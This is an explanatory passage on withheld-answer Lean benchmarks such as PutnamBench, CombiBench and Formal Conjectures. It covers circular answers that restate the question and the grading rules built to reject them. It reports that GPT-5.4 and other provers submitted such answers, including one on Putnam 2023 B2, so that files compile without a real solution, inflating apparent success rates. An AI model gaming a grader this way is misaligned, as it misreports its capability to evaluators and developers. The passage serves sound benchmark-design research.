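$$6(2x+y) = 125(y+2z), \qquad z^2(2x+y) = xy^2.$$

Setting $t = z/y$ and eliminating $x$ leaves the cubic $500t^3+250t^2-250t-119=0$, whose only positive root is $7/10$, so $(x,y,z)$ must be a whole-number multiple of $(245,10,7)$. The answer is therefore 245.

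In the formal version by Sun and colleagues, `Property` is the set of all possible values of $AB$, and the theorem is that some natural number is its least element. They show two proofs that compile. One supplies 245 as that number, and the other supplies `sInf Property`, Lean's notation for the set's greatest lower bound. For a nonempty set of natural numbers, the greatest lower bound is the least element, so the second answer only restates the question, which asks for the smallest possible $AB$.

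A proof with this answer still has to show that the set isn't empty, because an empty set has no least element. One triangle is enough for that, such as the one with $AB=490$, $AC=20$ and $AI=14$. The rest follows because every nonempty set of natural numbers has a least element. The solver can skip the cubic and doesn't have to show that no value below 245 works.

Sun and colleagues found a simpler case in an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at Putnam 2023 B2. The problem asks for the smallest number of 1s in the binary form of $2023n$, where $n$ is a positive integer. The answer is 3, partly because 2023 is divisible by 7 and no number with one or two 1s in binary is. GPT-5.4 submitted the minimization expression from the theorem itself instead of 3, so reflexivity was enough to complete the proof.

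A solver can't always copy the question directly into the answer slot. In the thread *fill in the blank*, Renshaw (2023) posted a Lean version of Problem 6 from the 1981 IMO, which defines a function $f$ by three recursive rules and asks for $f(4,1981)$. The slot comes before the theorem that introduces $f$ as a variable, so the solver can't write `f 4 1981` there. Siddhartha Gadgil pointed out in the same thread that reflexivity won't prove this one. But the three rules define the Ackermann function, which is in Mathlib, so a solver could put `ack 4 1981` in the slot and prove by induction that $f$ agrees with `ack`. This answer still just repeats the question, even though it takes a genuine, if routine, proof, so a grader can't recognize circular answers by looking for one-line proofs.

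### Why Lean is right to accept these proofs

Every theorem above is true. The expressions $\{x \mid x^2=4\}$ and $\{2,-2\}$ describe the same set, so a theorem that holds with one in the slot also holds with the other. Lean is designed to check the theorem, and it does so correctly.

No condition added to the theorem can accept $\{2,-2\}$ and reject the circular answer $\{x \mid x^2=4\}$, because the two sets are equal and anything true of one is true of the other. Only the way the solver wrote the answer differs, and a theorem about sets of real numbers cannot refer to that. Liu and colleagues similarly observe that "provably equal to the reference" is too weak a test for an answer, because the circular set is provably equal to the correct one.

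The circular answer $\{x \mid x^2=4\}$ gives the reader no new information, unlike $\{2,-2\}$, which lists the solutions. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on Mathlib, remarked in 2019 that students in Germany hand in the informal equivalent of such circular answers in exams.

### The 2024 debate about PutnamBench

On July 17, 2024, Adam Topaz objected to PutnamBench's yes-or-no questions on Zulip, the Lean community's forum, within an hour after Tsoukalas and colleagues announced the benchmark there. He wrote that putting the question itself in the answer slot would make the "if and only if" trivial.

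George Tsoukalas agreed that reflexivity would then prove the theorem. He thought it would be easy to insist on `True` or `False` for yes-or-no questions, but he had no general rule. An answer should be in "closed form", roughly an explicit expression with nothing left to work out, but what counts as closed form depends on the problem and the type of answer. The team had not tried to define the term, and he suggested that the community discuss it.

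Eric Wieser saw no real difference between yes-or-no questions and questions that ask for a set, since both have the same weakness. He thought the benchmark could reasonably declare the matter out of scope.

Topaz mostly agreed but wanted to keep yes-or-no questions in scope. His idea was to change the slot's type from `Prop` to `Bool`. The type `Prop` contains every proposition, whereas `Bool` has only the two values `true` and `false`, so the solver would seem to have to pick one. He withdrew the idea two minutes later, and afterwards posted an example using the Riemann hypothesis, which was still an open problem. Slightly rewritten, it is:

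```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def rh_answer : Bool := decide RiemannHypothesis

theorem rh_question : RiemannHypothesis ↔ rh_answer = true := by
  simp [rh_answer]
```

Here `decide` turns a proposition into `true` if it holds and `false` if it doesn't. Lean normally requires a procedure to determine which. Opening `Classical` removes that requirement, because in classical logic every proposition is either true or false. So `rh_answer` must be `true` or `false`, and the theorem is correct, but we can't learn from the definition or the theorem whether the Riemann hypothesis holds.

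Topaz also doubted that forcing the answer to be `True` or `False` would help, because one can prove in Lean that any proposition $P$ is either true or false. Mario Carneiro replied that proving "$P$ is true or false", which takes one line and doesn't reveal which, is a different task from proving or disproving $P$. The latter is much harder, since proving $P \leftrightarrow \text{True}$ amounts to proving $P$. He said that if solvers had to write `True` or `False` literally, a proof for the Riemann hypothesis question would earn the million-dollar prize.

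Carneiro's condition therefore requires the expression as written to be in normal form, meaning fully worked out. An expression that Lean would still have to reduce does not qualify, so for a question about a number, `4` would pass but `2 + 2` would not. A program can check this by inspecting the expression from outside the theorem.

Carneiro also questioned the assumption behind Topaz's objection that the solver fills both blanks in a PutnamBench file and succeeds if the file compiles. The format doesn't require this. As Carneiro understood it, the team had split the work into guessing the answer and proving the theorem for a given answer. If someone judges the guess separately, a circular answer is rejected at that point, however easy it is to prove.

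Topaz and Carneiro were both right, about different tasks. A grader who only checks that the completed file compiles can't rule out circular answers. This didn't affect the first PutnamBench results, because the team had filled in the correct answers themselves. Wieser's position works for a collection of statements, but it gives no usable score when the answer is withheld. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of research problems in Lean, takes much the same position. Its documentation states that an answer with a valid proof doesn't by itself solve a problem, and that judging whether an answer is meaningful is outside the project's scope. For example, one of its open problems asks for the fewest colors that can color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 match, and the answer slot would accept "the fewest colors that can do this", which only restates the question.

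### Closed forms and restricted types

A normal form is easy to specify for truth values but harder for other answers. In *meaning of "determine number"*, a discussion started by Skrivan (2022), Damiano Testa asked whether $\binom{n+1}{2}$ is a better answer than $\sum_{i \le n} i$, and why. Most people would prefer the binomial, but he found that preference tricky to justify in absolute terms. Requiring plain numerals wouldn't work either, because the answer to the 1981 problem is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, which is far too large to write out in digits.

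Human graders seem to manage without a definition of an acceptable answer. Joseph Myers looked up the marking scheme for Problem 3 of the 2006 IMO, whose answer is $9\sqrt2/32$, and found nothing on which forms of that number were acceptable.

Another approach is to choose a type that only real answers can have. The idea goes back at least to 2019 and the IMO Grand Challenge, a project to build a program that could win a gold medal using formal proofs. Rute (2019), in *How to help?*, asked what the Lean community could contribute, and Daniel Selsam pointed to this design problem. Selsam, writing as dselsam, in *Determine*, took as his example Problem 1 of the 2019 IMO, which asks for all functions $f$ from the integers to the integers with

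$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

for all $a$ and $b$. The solutions are $f(x)=0$ and $f(x)=2x+c$ for any integer $c$. A solver could instead supply the set of functions satisfying the equation. Selsam considered several types that might prevent this, and none of them worked:

- He could require a set with a procedure for testing membership. But no procedure can test whether two arbitrary functions on the integers are equal, so this rules out the correct answer too.
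- He could require a finite list or an infinite sequence of solutions. This excludes reasonable answers such as the interval from 0 to 1, which no sequence can list. It also lets in bad ones, because Floris van Doorn showed that a solver who proves only that the solutions *could* be listed can get such a sequence from the axiom of choice.
- Even a finite list is not enough. Problem 4 of the same exam asks for all pairs of positive integers $(n,k)$ with $k! = (2^n-1)(2^n-2)(2^n-4)\cdots(2^n-2^{n-1})$. The only ones are $(1,1)$ and $(2,3)$. Van Doorn imagined a program that proves only that $n$ and $k$ are below $10^{10^{100}}$. It could then define its answer as the list of all pairs below that bound that satisfy the equation. Lean can check the proof without ever computing the list, whereas an IMO grader would reject a solution that leaves out so much work.

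The 2022 discussion ran into the same difficulty. Testa suggested asking for a polynomial with integer coefficients that has the answer as a root. Wieser replied with $X - m$, where $m$ is defined only as the least number with the required property. When the answer is an integer, this polynomial meets the requirement, but its constant term is still defined by restating the problem. Selsam's note concluded that people would have to inspect the answers, and *Compfiles*, a catalog of competition problems in Lean, has a checker that prints the answers for a human to judge.

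### Proving that an answer exists without finding it

Van Doorn's point about choice applies to find-one problems as well. Suppose the task is to find a real number $x$ with $x^3+x=10$. The left side is 0 at $x=0$ and 30 at $x=3$, and it changes continuously, so somewhere in between it equals 10. Let `root_exists` be a Lean proof of this. Then the solver can write:

```lean
noncomputable def root : ℝ := Classical.choose root_exists

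theorem root_works : root ^ 3 + root = 10 :=
  Classical.choose_spec root_exists
```

`Classical.choose` takes a proof that an object with some property exists and returns such an object, without indicating which one. `Classical.choose_spec` proves that the returned object has the property. The solution is 2, but that value appears nowhere in the file.

In a find-all problem, the solver can give the circular answer without any real work, because the set of all solutions always exists, even if it is empty. In a find-one problem, the solver must at least prove that a solution exists. That can be serious mathematics, and mathematicians value existence proofs that give no example, but a contest solver who is told to "find" a solution is expected to give one explicitly.

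Liu and colleagues tried to prevent proofs that contain no real answer in Formal Problem-Solving, the framework they propose in *Beyond Theorem Proving*. The solver starts from the claim that an answer exists, which the framework immediately splits into a hole for the answer and a goal to prove about whatever fills it. The two are linked, so the solver can't finish without filling the hole. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the solver can prove existence separately, apply the axiom of choice, and fill the hole with the result.

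Banning the axiom of choice wouldn't solve the problem. Commelin suggested in 2019 that answers should be constructive, meaning that they avoid this axiom. Selsam replied that for many types, including the natural numbers, Lean can prove the relevant form of choice as a theorem. If a solver can prove that some natural number works and can test each one, then "the first number that passes the test" is a constructive answer, even if nobody runs the search. Van Doorn's enormous list doesn't need the axiom either.

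### What the soundness theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that Formal Problem-Solving is sound, which means that every answer it produces satisfies the conditions of the problem. The proof is short because, once the solver has finished, Lean already has an expression in the hole and a proof that this expression meets the conditions.

A stricter format for find-all problems separates finding the answer from checking it. The answer is a proposition $A$ about a candidate $x$, and the solver has to prove that $A$ is equivalent to the original condition. For $x^2=4$, the solver derives "$x=2$ or $x=-2$" from the equation, then proves that both values satisfy it.

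A completeness theorem proves the forward direction, that every true solution satisfies $A$. This is a weak guarantee by itself, because "$x<3$" also passes even though it allows values that aren't solutions. A soundness theorem proves the backward direction, that everything satisfying $A$ is a true solution. Together, the two theorems prove that $A$ is equivalent to the correct answer.

The equation $x^2=4$ is also equivalent to the correct answer. A solver who puts it in the hole can complete both parts at once, and both theorems hold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut, so their definition of a correct answer requires a proof and also says the answer should agree with human intuition. In their example, "$\lim_{n\to\infty} 2/n$" is a valid answer when the task is to calculate that limit, but a person would want 0.

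When an answer-withheld file compiles with no `sorry` or added axioms, the expression in the answer slot equals a correct answer to the formal question. But a reader may be unable to tell from the expression what that answer is, and the model may not have worked it out. A circular answer doesn't show that the model was unable to find a real one, since it may just have been the easiest way to get the file to compile.

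If a grader counts every file that compiles, the total is only an upper limit on how many problems the model solved with a real answer. It can even exceed the same model's score when the answers are provided. For example, the model has to prove that no smaller value is possible if the AIME theorem already contains the answer 245, but it can avoid that proof by entering `sInf Property` if the answer is left blank.

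## Rules for deciding whether a supplied answer counts

When a benchmark withholds the answer, the grader needs a rule for deciding whether the expression the solver supplies counts as an answer. Some research groups compare the expression with a reference answer, and others restrict how the solver may write it. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not asking the solver to supply an answer.

Suppose a problem asks for the real solutions of $x^2=4$, and the reference answer is `{2, -2}`. One solver submits `{-2, 2}`, which lists the same solutions in a different order. Another submits `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}`, which is circular because it restates the equation. Both solvers can supply proofs that Lean accepts.

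### Comparing the answer with a reference

CombiBench's grading procedure is called Fine-Eval, short for "Fill-in-the-blank in Lean Evaluation". Liu and colleagues first apply the conditions on the submitted code described earlier. If the file meets them, the grader turns to the answer:

1. If the supplied answer matches the reference exactly, the problem counts as solved.
2. If not, the grader writes a small Lean theorem claiming that the two are equal, and tries to prove it with the tactics `rfl` and `norm_num`. The tactic `rfl` succeeds when both sides reduce to the same expression, and `norm_num` simplifies numerical expressions.
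3. If both tactics fail, the grader gives the equality to the model and asks for a proof. The proof must compile and may have at most 42 characters, not counting spaces and line breaks.

For the honest answer, the theorem in step 2 is:

```lean
example : ({-2, 2} : Set ℝ) = {2, -2} := by
  try rfl
  try norm_num
```

Here `rfl` fails because the order differs. If `norm_num` fails too, the model can still write a short proof in step 3, `exact Set.pair_comm _ _`, which cites the library's lemma that order doesn't matter in a two-element set.

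For the circular answer, the theorem in step 2 is `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = {2, -2}`, the same theorem as in the answer-given setting. A model could therefore submit a circular answer, see the reference answer in step 3, and then only have to prove the answer-given version. CombiBench sets the 42-character limit to prevent this. The limit is crude because it also rejects non-circular answers that need a longer proof to match the reference, such as a very different formula for the same sequence.

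The team's own illustration has a model answering 10/20 where the reference is 1/2. Both tactics fail, and the model then proves the equality itself. (This is a little odd, because `norm_num` normally proves $10/20=1/2$ at once when it is given the numbers.)

A simpler version of Fine-Eval needs only one model call. It tries only an exact match and then `rfl`, so it would reject the correct answer `{-2, 2}`. Liu and colleagues found that the two versions gave identical results for the models they tested, and inferred that the models' answers were typically either completely right or completely wrong. The evidence for this is thin, since no model solved more than seven of the 100 problems and only 45 of the problems have an answer slot.

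In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues use more tactics and no second model call. They call their rule Restricted Propositional Equivalence. Write $\hat a$ for the supplied answer, $\bar a$ for the reference, $V$ for the variables in the problem and $\Phi$ for its assumptions. The answer counts if a fixed set of five tactics can prove

$$\forall V.\; \Phi \to \hat a = \bar a.$$

The assumptions are there because two answers may be equal only under those assumptions. For example, if a problem states that $x \ge 0$, then $|x|$ and $x$ are the same answer.

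The restriction matters because Lean has several degrees of equality. Two expressions are syntactically equal if they have the same written structure. They are definitionally equal if Lean can turn one into the other by unfolding definitions and computing, which is what `rfl` tests. They are propositionally equal if there is any proof that they are equal. Definitional equality is too strict for grading because it doesn't cover $2+1$ and $1+2$ when these are real numbers, while propositional equality is too loose because it would accept a circular answer. Allowing only a few weak tactics effectively requires the two answers to be obviously equal. Besides `rfl` and `norm_num`, the tactics are `ring_nf`, which handles algebraic identities, `rw_search`, which rewrites repeatedly using library lemmas, and `aesop`, a general search through simple steps.

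The rule exists because people want simple answers, but simplicity is hard to define. Whoever wrote the reference answer has already judged what counts as simple, so requiring the supplied answer to be close to the reference is enough.

Comparing text would work much less well because it would reject equivalent answers that are written differently. The set $\{x \in \mathbb{R} \mid 0 \le x \le 1\}$, the interval $[0,1]$ and Lean's `Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1` are all the same object. Lean defines `Set.Icc` as the set of numbers between two endpoints, so `rfl` is enough to prove that the first and third are equal. Numerical comparison can wrongly accept 0.99999997 when the answer is 1.

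To test their rule against human judgment, Liu and colleagues sampled 300 items from the test set of xVerify, a dataset of questions with model-written solutions that people have marked right or wrong. A program extracted the final answers, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 turned each answer and its reference into a Lean equality. The rule accepted 97.18% of the answers that people had marked right and none that they had marked wrong. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.9732.

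These figures fit a sample with 142 right answers, of which the rule accepted 138, and 158 wrong ones, all of which it rejected. The rule and the human markers then agree on 296 of 300 items, a share of $p_o = 0.9867$. Chance alone would produce agreement on a share of $p_e = 0.5021$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.9867 - 0.5021}{1 - 0.5021} \approx 0.973.$$

This is very good agreement, but the sample probably contained few circular answers, because a model writing in English has little reason to reply "the set of solutions of the equation".

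The rule should still handle the $x^2=4$ example correctly. Reordering a pair is a simple step, but proving that $\{x \mid x^2=4\}$ equals $\{2,-2\}$ requires factoring $x^2-4$ as $(x-2)(x+2)$, a factorization that none of the five tactics is designed to find.

A circular answer can pass either procedure when the tactics can easily settle the question. Suppose a problem asks whether $2^{32}+1$ is prime, and the solver submits `Nat.Prime (2 ^ 32 + 1)` instead of `False`. The grader has to prove that these two propositions are equal, and `norm_num` can do it because it includes a test for primes. The answer then passes even though the solver hasn't decided whether the number is prime. Similarly, if a problem asks how many subsets $\{1,2,3\}$ has and the solver submits the expression "the number of subsets of $\{1,2,3\}$", `rfl` can evaluate it and confirm that it equals 8.

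Both procedures also reject some correct answers to problems that ask for any one example. Suppose the task is to give a Fermat number that isn't prime, and the reference answer is $2^{32}+1$. The number $2^{64}+1$ is also correct, since 274,177 divides it, but it doesn't equal the reference.

### Restricting how the solver writes the answer

Sun and colleagues check how an answer is written instead of comparing it with a reference. Each problem has an admissible vocabulary, a list of the Lean constants that may occur in an answer. A constant here is anything with a name in Lean or its library. For instance, the plus sign stands for the constant `HAdd.hAdd`, and Lean builds numerals such as 245 with `OfNat.ofNat`.

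To apply the check, a program has Lean translate the answer into its internal form and collects every constant that occurs there. It ignores the ones that Lean adds for bookkeeping, such as type information. Writing $A$ for the list and $\Psi$ for the answer, the answer is admissible if

$$\mathrm{UsedConstants}(\Psi) \subseteq A.$$

The checker has a separate switch that permits or forbids the symbol ∀, because ∀ is part of Lean's core language and not a constant. The proof, not the vocabulary check, establishes that the answer is correct, so the grader doesn't need a reference answer.

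The team assigned the lists by rules based on a problem's source and answer type. The AIME list has a single entry, `OfNat.ofNat`, because AIME answers are whole numbers. The list for the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament adds arithmetic, powers, square roots, $\pi$ and the exponential function. The Putnam list also includes factorials, binomial coefficients, remainders, rounding, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Lists for answers that are sets, pairs or functions include further constants. Another list contains only `True` and `False`, which enforces the rule for yes-or-no questions that Mario Carneiro described in the PutnamBench debate.

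In the AIME triangle problem, the checker accepts 245 but rejects the circular answer `sInf Property`, which expands into an expression with ten different constants, because only `OfNat.ofNat` is on the list of allowed constants. It would also reject `240 + 5`, which seems reasonable for a contest that expects a single integer. In Putnam 2023 B2, where the answer is 3, GPT-5.4's circular answer also used ten constants. The Putnam list allows multiplication, numerals and the function that gives a number's digits, but not the other seven, which include `sInf` and `setOf`, the constant behind set-builder notation.

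For $x^2=4$, a list that covers only explicitly written sets accepts `{-2, 2}` and rejects `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}`. But some problems have no explicit answer of that kind. When Sun and colleagues checked their lists against PutnamBench's reference answers, the lists covered 301 of 346 (87%). They repaired the other 45 by hand. Of these, 25 needed quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), 20 needed set-builder notation, five needed unusual constants and three needed sums or products. Some needed several of these.

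Each repair admits more legitimate answers but can also admit circular ones. Once the list permits set-builder notation, equations and powers, `{x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}` is admissible. The harm depends on the problem. In Putnam 2008 B5, about functions that preserve denominators, the correct answer needs the phrase "for some integer $n$", so the team allowed quantifiers. Copying the question into the answer slot is still ruled out there, because it would require `ContDiff`, Lean's constant for continuous differentiability, which isn't on the list.

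Even the ordinary Putnam list lets some circular answers through. Putnam 1986 A2 asks for the last digit of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{10^{20000}}{10^{100}+3} \right\rfloor.$$

The answer is 3, but a solver could enter the expression itself followed by "modulo 10", using only numerals, addition, powers, division, rounding and remainders, which are all on the Putnam list. Sun and colleagues inspected the accepted answers by hand and found no circular ones, though there were few to inspect.

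The method also depends on reference answers for checking its lists, though not for grading. The team found the 45 gaps by comparing the lists with known answers. An open problem has no known answer, so nobody can be sure in advance that its list contains what the answer will need.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower restriction in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. A language model first suggests several answers in ordinary language. A prover then receives all the candidates together and tries to prove at least one of them. If every candidate is an integer or a finite decimal, the prover may also propose its own answer, which must be an integer or a finite decimal too. Otherwise, it must choose among the candidates.

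The restriction is mainly useful in training. If developers reward a prover whenever Lean accepts its file, the prover can learn to enter circular answers instead of solving problems. Lin and colleagues say that preventing this previously required a reference answer. Their rule doesn't need one, because a plain number can't restate the question.

If the candidates for the AIME triangle problem are 240 and 250, the prover may propose 245, but not `sInf Property`. If the candidates for $x^2=4$ are the incomplete sets $\{2\}$ and $\{-2\}$, neither is provable, and the prover can't propose $\{2,-2\}$ because the candidates are sets. It also can't propose the correct answer if every candidate is an integer and the answer is $1/3$ or $\sqrt2$. The rule applies only to new answers, so it wouldn't stop a circular answer that was already among the candidates.

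Rules about the form of an answer also don't help if the formal statement is wrong. In one of the team's examples, children share 12 candies and each child gets four, so there are three children. The formal version left out the four candies and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted a proof for 6 as well as for 3. A rule about form would allow 6 because it is an integer, but a comparison with the reference answer would catch the error.

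### Removing the answer slot

Yes-or-no questions don't need an answer slot, because the solver can prove either the claim or its negation. For example, a solver settles whether $2^{32}+1$ is prime by proving that it isn't. This format rules out circular answers such as "it is prime if and only if it is prime", which is neither the claim nor its negation.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses this format for 68 conjectures from problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all of them open in August 2026. A tool called comparator checks each submission against a trusted copy of the problem, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof through the kernel. No answer check is necessary after that. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in the fall that people or AI systems had since solved 17 of the problems.

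The format works less well when a problem asks for a value. One Erdős problem, discussed earlier, asks for the fewest colors needed for the plane. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number. Proving any of them settles the question, but disproving one only narrows the answer to two numbers. This approach is close to the miniF2F team's suggestion for multiple-choice questions, and both require a short list of possible answers to be known in advance. A problem that asks for all functions with some property usually has no such list.

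A conjecture could also be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof and any solver would fail.

Benchmarks of open problems that ask for an object or a formula must judge answers without a reference answer or a proof. HorizonMath, for example, accepts a conjectured formula if its value agrees to high precision with a number computed separately. A solver could pass this test by entering the number itself, or a procedure that computes it, so HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such entries. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that passing such a numerical test is evidence for a formula but does not prove it.

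*Formal Conjectures* originally used the same notation for questions that ask for a value and for yes-or-no questions. The formalizer wrote `answer(sorry)` in the theorem where the answer belonged. When the question asked for a value, the solver replaced `sorry` with the value. For a yes-or-no question about a proposition `P`, the theorem was `answer(sorry) ↔ P`, and the solver was supposed to replace `sorry` with `True` or `False`.

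During 2026 the maintainers replaced this notation. A question about the smallest number with some property `P` now has this form:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

This is much like PutnamBench's slot. The answer has its own definition, so it can be blanked out to test a system on a solved problem without changing the theorem. The definition also fixes the answer's type. If a theorem says only `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, a solver can fill the gap with the rational number 1 or the natural number 0. Both are right, because division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, which makes `1 / 2` equal to 0. Declaring the answer to be a rational number makes 1 the only correct answer.

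Yes-or-no questions no longer have an answer slot. The theorem states `P`, and the solver proves either `P` or its negation, as in FrontierMath Erdős. The maintainers wanted statements that were easier to check with comparator, and they had found that quantifiers were easy to misplace in the old form. For example, one problem asks whether there is a group that can be split in a certain way into cosets of different sizes. An early version introduced the group before the "if and only if", so entering `True` would have meant claiming that every group with more than one element can be split this way.

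When the supplied answer is a value, Lean still "cannot judge whether the answer itself is mathematically meaningful", as the maintainers cautioned earlier. They inspect by hand any result that appears to settle an open conjecture.

| Check | Reference answer needed for grading? | Answers it covers | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Eval | Yes | Any type | Accepts circular answers that `rfl` or `norm_num` can evaluate; rejects valid alternatives in find-one problems and matches that need long proofs |
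| Restricted Propositional Equivalence | Yes | Any type | Accepts circular answers that its tactics can evaluate; rejects valid alternatives in find-one problems |
| Admissible vocabulary | No, though building the lists used them | Any type, with a suitable list | Accepts circular answers made of permitted constants; rejects honest answers that need a missing constant |
| Integers and decimals only | No | New answers that are plain numbers | Excludes new fractions such as $1/3$, roots, sets and functions; doesn't screen the original candidates |
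| Prove or disprove | No | Yes-or-no questions, or a short list of values | Can't express most find-all problems; impossible if the claim is independent of the axioms |
| Separate definition plus human inspection | No | Any type | Slow, and depends on the inspector's judgment |

### How many compiled answers fail

To measure the effect of the vocabulary check, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, and counted the compiled solutions with and without the check. The models attempted the 346 answer problems in PutnamBench and 75 high-school contest problems from 2026, collected by the MathArena project. The apparent rate below is the share of problems for which at least one file compiled, and the real rate is the share for which a compiled file also had an admissible answer.

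| Model | Problems | Attempts per problem | Admissible | Inadmissible | Apparent rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | PutnamBench (346) | 4 | 8 | 134 | 41.0% | 2.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | PutnamBench (346) | 32 | 7 | 99 | 30.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | MathArena (75) | 32 | 13 | 19 | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | MathArena (75) | 32 | 7 | 18 | 33.3% | 9.3% |

On PutnamBench, 94% of GPT-5.4's apparent successes and 93% of Goedel-Prover's had inadmissible answers. So GPT-5.4's apparent success rate is almost 18 times its real one.

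The apparent rates also don't reflect how difficult the problems are. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover's apparent rates on the two collections are nearly equal, at 31% and 33%, but its real rate is more than four times as high on the high-school problems. This makes sense if most of the inadmissible answers are circular, because copying the question into the answer slot is often no harder for a Putnam problem than for an easier one.

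"Inadmissible" is a slightly wider category than "circular", because a non-circular answer can use a constant that isn't on the list. But even if half of GPT-5.4's 134 inadmissible answers on PutnamBench were non-circular, the 67 circular ones would still outnumber its 8 admissible answers by about eight to one.

*Beyond Theorem Proving*, by Liu and colleagues, reports the same pattern for four older provers, tested on 324 answer problems adapted from PutnamBench with a different check, Restricted Propositional Equivalence. For 133 of the problems (41%), LeanSTaR produced solutions that compiled but whose answers failed the check, and it produced none whose answer passed. The other three provers had answers rejected on 17% to 28% of the problems. One of them solved a single problem, and the other two solved none.

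Liu and colleagues also tried the stricter format for find-all problems described earlier. With DeepSeek-V3 as the solver, rejected answers appeared in at most about 1% of the problems in each of three collections. The model solved about 22% of the problems adapted from miniF2F and had no answers rejected there, so the low rate wasn't simply the result of submitting nothing. They suggest that provers trained on ordinary theorems have learned to fill a gap with any expression of the right type. Their comparison can't separate that explanation from the effect of the format, because DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model and worked from sample solutions, while the four models in the looser format were specialized provers.

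## Tests of the same problems with and without the answer

The most direct way to measure how much a supplied answer helps is a paired test, which gives a model the same problems twice, once with the answer slots filled in and once with them empty. Comparing scores on different problems is much less informative. For instance, *Construction-Verification* (2026) is a Lean benchmark of applied mathematics with construction tasks and a control group of ordinary theorems. The theorems are separate problems, so they may be easier or harder than the constructions.

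Three groups have published tests of provers on the same competition problems with and without the answer. Withholding the answer made almost no difference in one group's tests and halved the scores in another's. In the third group's tests, the same prover's score fell by a little or by a lot, depending on who had to fill in the answer.

### Half as many problems solved

In *Beyond Theorem Proving*, Liu and colleagues ran four provers on three collections: FormalMath500 (387 problems from MATH), MiniF2F-Solving (375 problems) and PutnamBench-Solving (324 problems). When the answer was given, the provers had to prove it correct. When it was withheld, a problem counted as solved only if the prover's answer also passed Restricted Propositional Equivalence, the comparison with a reference answer described earlier.

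The headline figures are the best rates that any of the four achieved. Without and with the answer, these were 23.77% and 47.55% on FormalMath500, 27.47% and 53.60% on MiniF2F-Solving, and 0.31% and 1.54% on PutnamBench-Solving. The last pair looks like a fivefold difference, but it is one problem against five. The MiniF2F pair compares two different provers, since InternLM2.5-StepProver did best without the answers and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did best with them. Converting the percentages to problem counts gives a fairer comparison:

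| Prover | FormalMath500 (387), without / with | MiniF2F-Solving (375), without / with | PutnamBench-Solving (324), without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 92 / 184 | 103 / 190 | 0 / 5 |
| LeanSTaR | 91 / 168 | 91 / 185 | 0 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 86 / 180 | 84 / 201 | 1 / 5 |
| TheoremLlama | 62 / 17 | 49 / 29 | 0 / 1 |

On the two easier collections, the first three provers solved about half as many problems without the answer as with it (42% to 54%).

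TheoremLlama solved more problems with the answer withheld than with it given. This is strange, because a correct solution to the answer-withheld version normally contains a proof of the answer-given version. Liu and colleagues write that they double-checked the results. The format is probably part of the reason, because the answer check accepts circular answers that its tactics can evaluate, such as $2+3\cdot 4$ in place of 14. If provers often passed with such answers, the answer-withheld counts are too high for all four provers, and the real loss from withholding the answer is larger than the table suggests.

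But another feature of the test makes the loss look too large. On FormalMath500, InternLM2.5-StepProver scored 92 lower without the answers than with them, and on 75 problems it submitted answers that failed the check. This prover builds a proof step by step until no goals remain, so a circular answer can end the search before the prover has tried to find a real one. We don't know how many of the 75 it could otherwise have solved.

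Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The prover has to derive the unknown answer, and it has to keep track of a hole linked to the goal throughout the proof. Deriving the answer is part of the original mathematics problem, but tracking the hole is a requirement of the format, and provers trained on ordinary theorems have had little practice with it. The test doesn't show how much of the drop comes from each.

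### Scores too low to fall

For CombiBench, Liu and colleagues tested ten models with up to 16 attempts per problem. Each cell below shows how many of the 100 problems a model solved after 1, 8 and 16 attempts.

| Model | Answer given | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 2, 6, 7 | 1, 4, 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
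| o1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| QwQ | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |
| o3-mini | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Goedel-Prover, STP, Leanabell-Prover | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At 16 attempts, the scores add up to 20 with the answer and 18 without. Liu and colleagues attribute the small difference for the general-purpose models to strong informal reasoning, which would let the models find the answers anyway.

This may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it because the scores are so close to zero that they could hardly fall. Also, only 45 of the 100 problems have an answer slot. The other 55 are proof problems, which are the same in both settings. If all seven problems that Kimina-Prover solved were proof problems, its score could not have changed, however much the answers help.

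In *Discover and Prove*, Liu and colleagues report that one version of their system solved ten CombiBench problems with the answers withheld, but only two of these were answer problems. Another version solved nine, including one answer problem. If the seven problems Kimina-Prover solved were a similar mix, one or two of them needed an answer, and halving that number would lower its score by about one problem. Chance alone can change a score by that much. o3-mini solved one more problem without the answers than with them, and it is hard to see how withholding an answer could have helped.

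So CombiBench doesn't show that withholding the answer is harmless, even though its best prover scored 7 in both settings.

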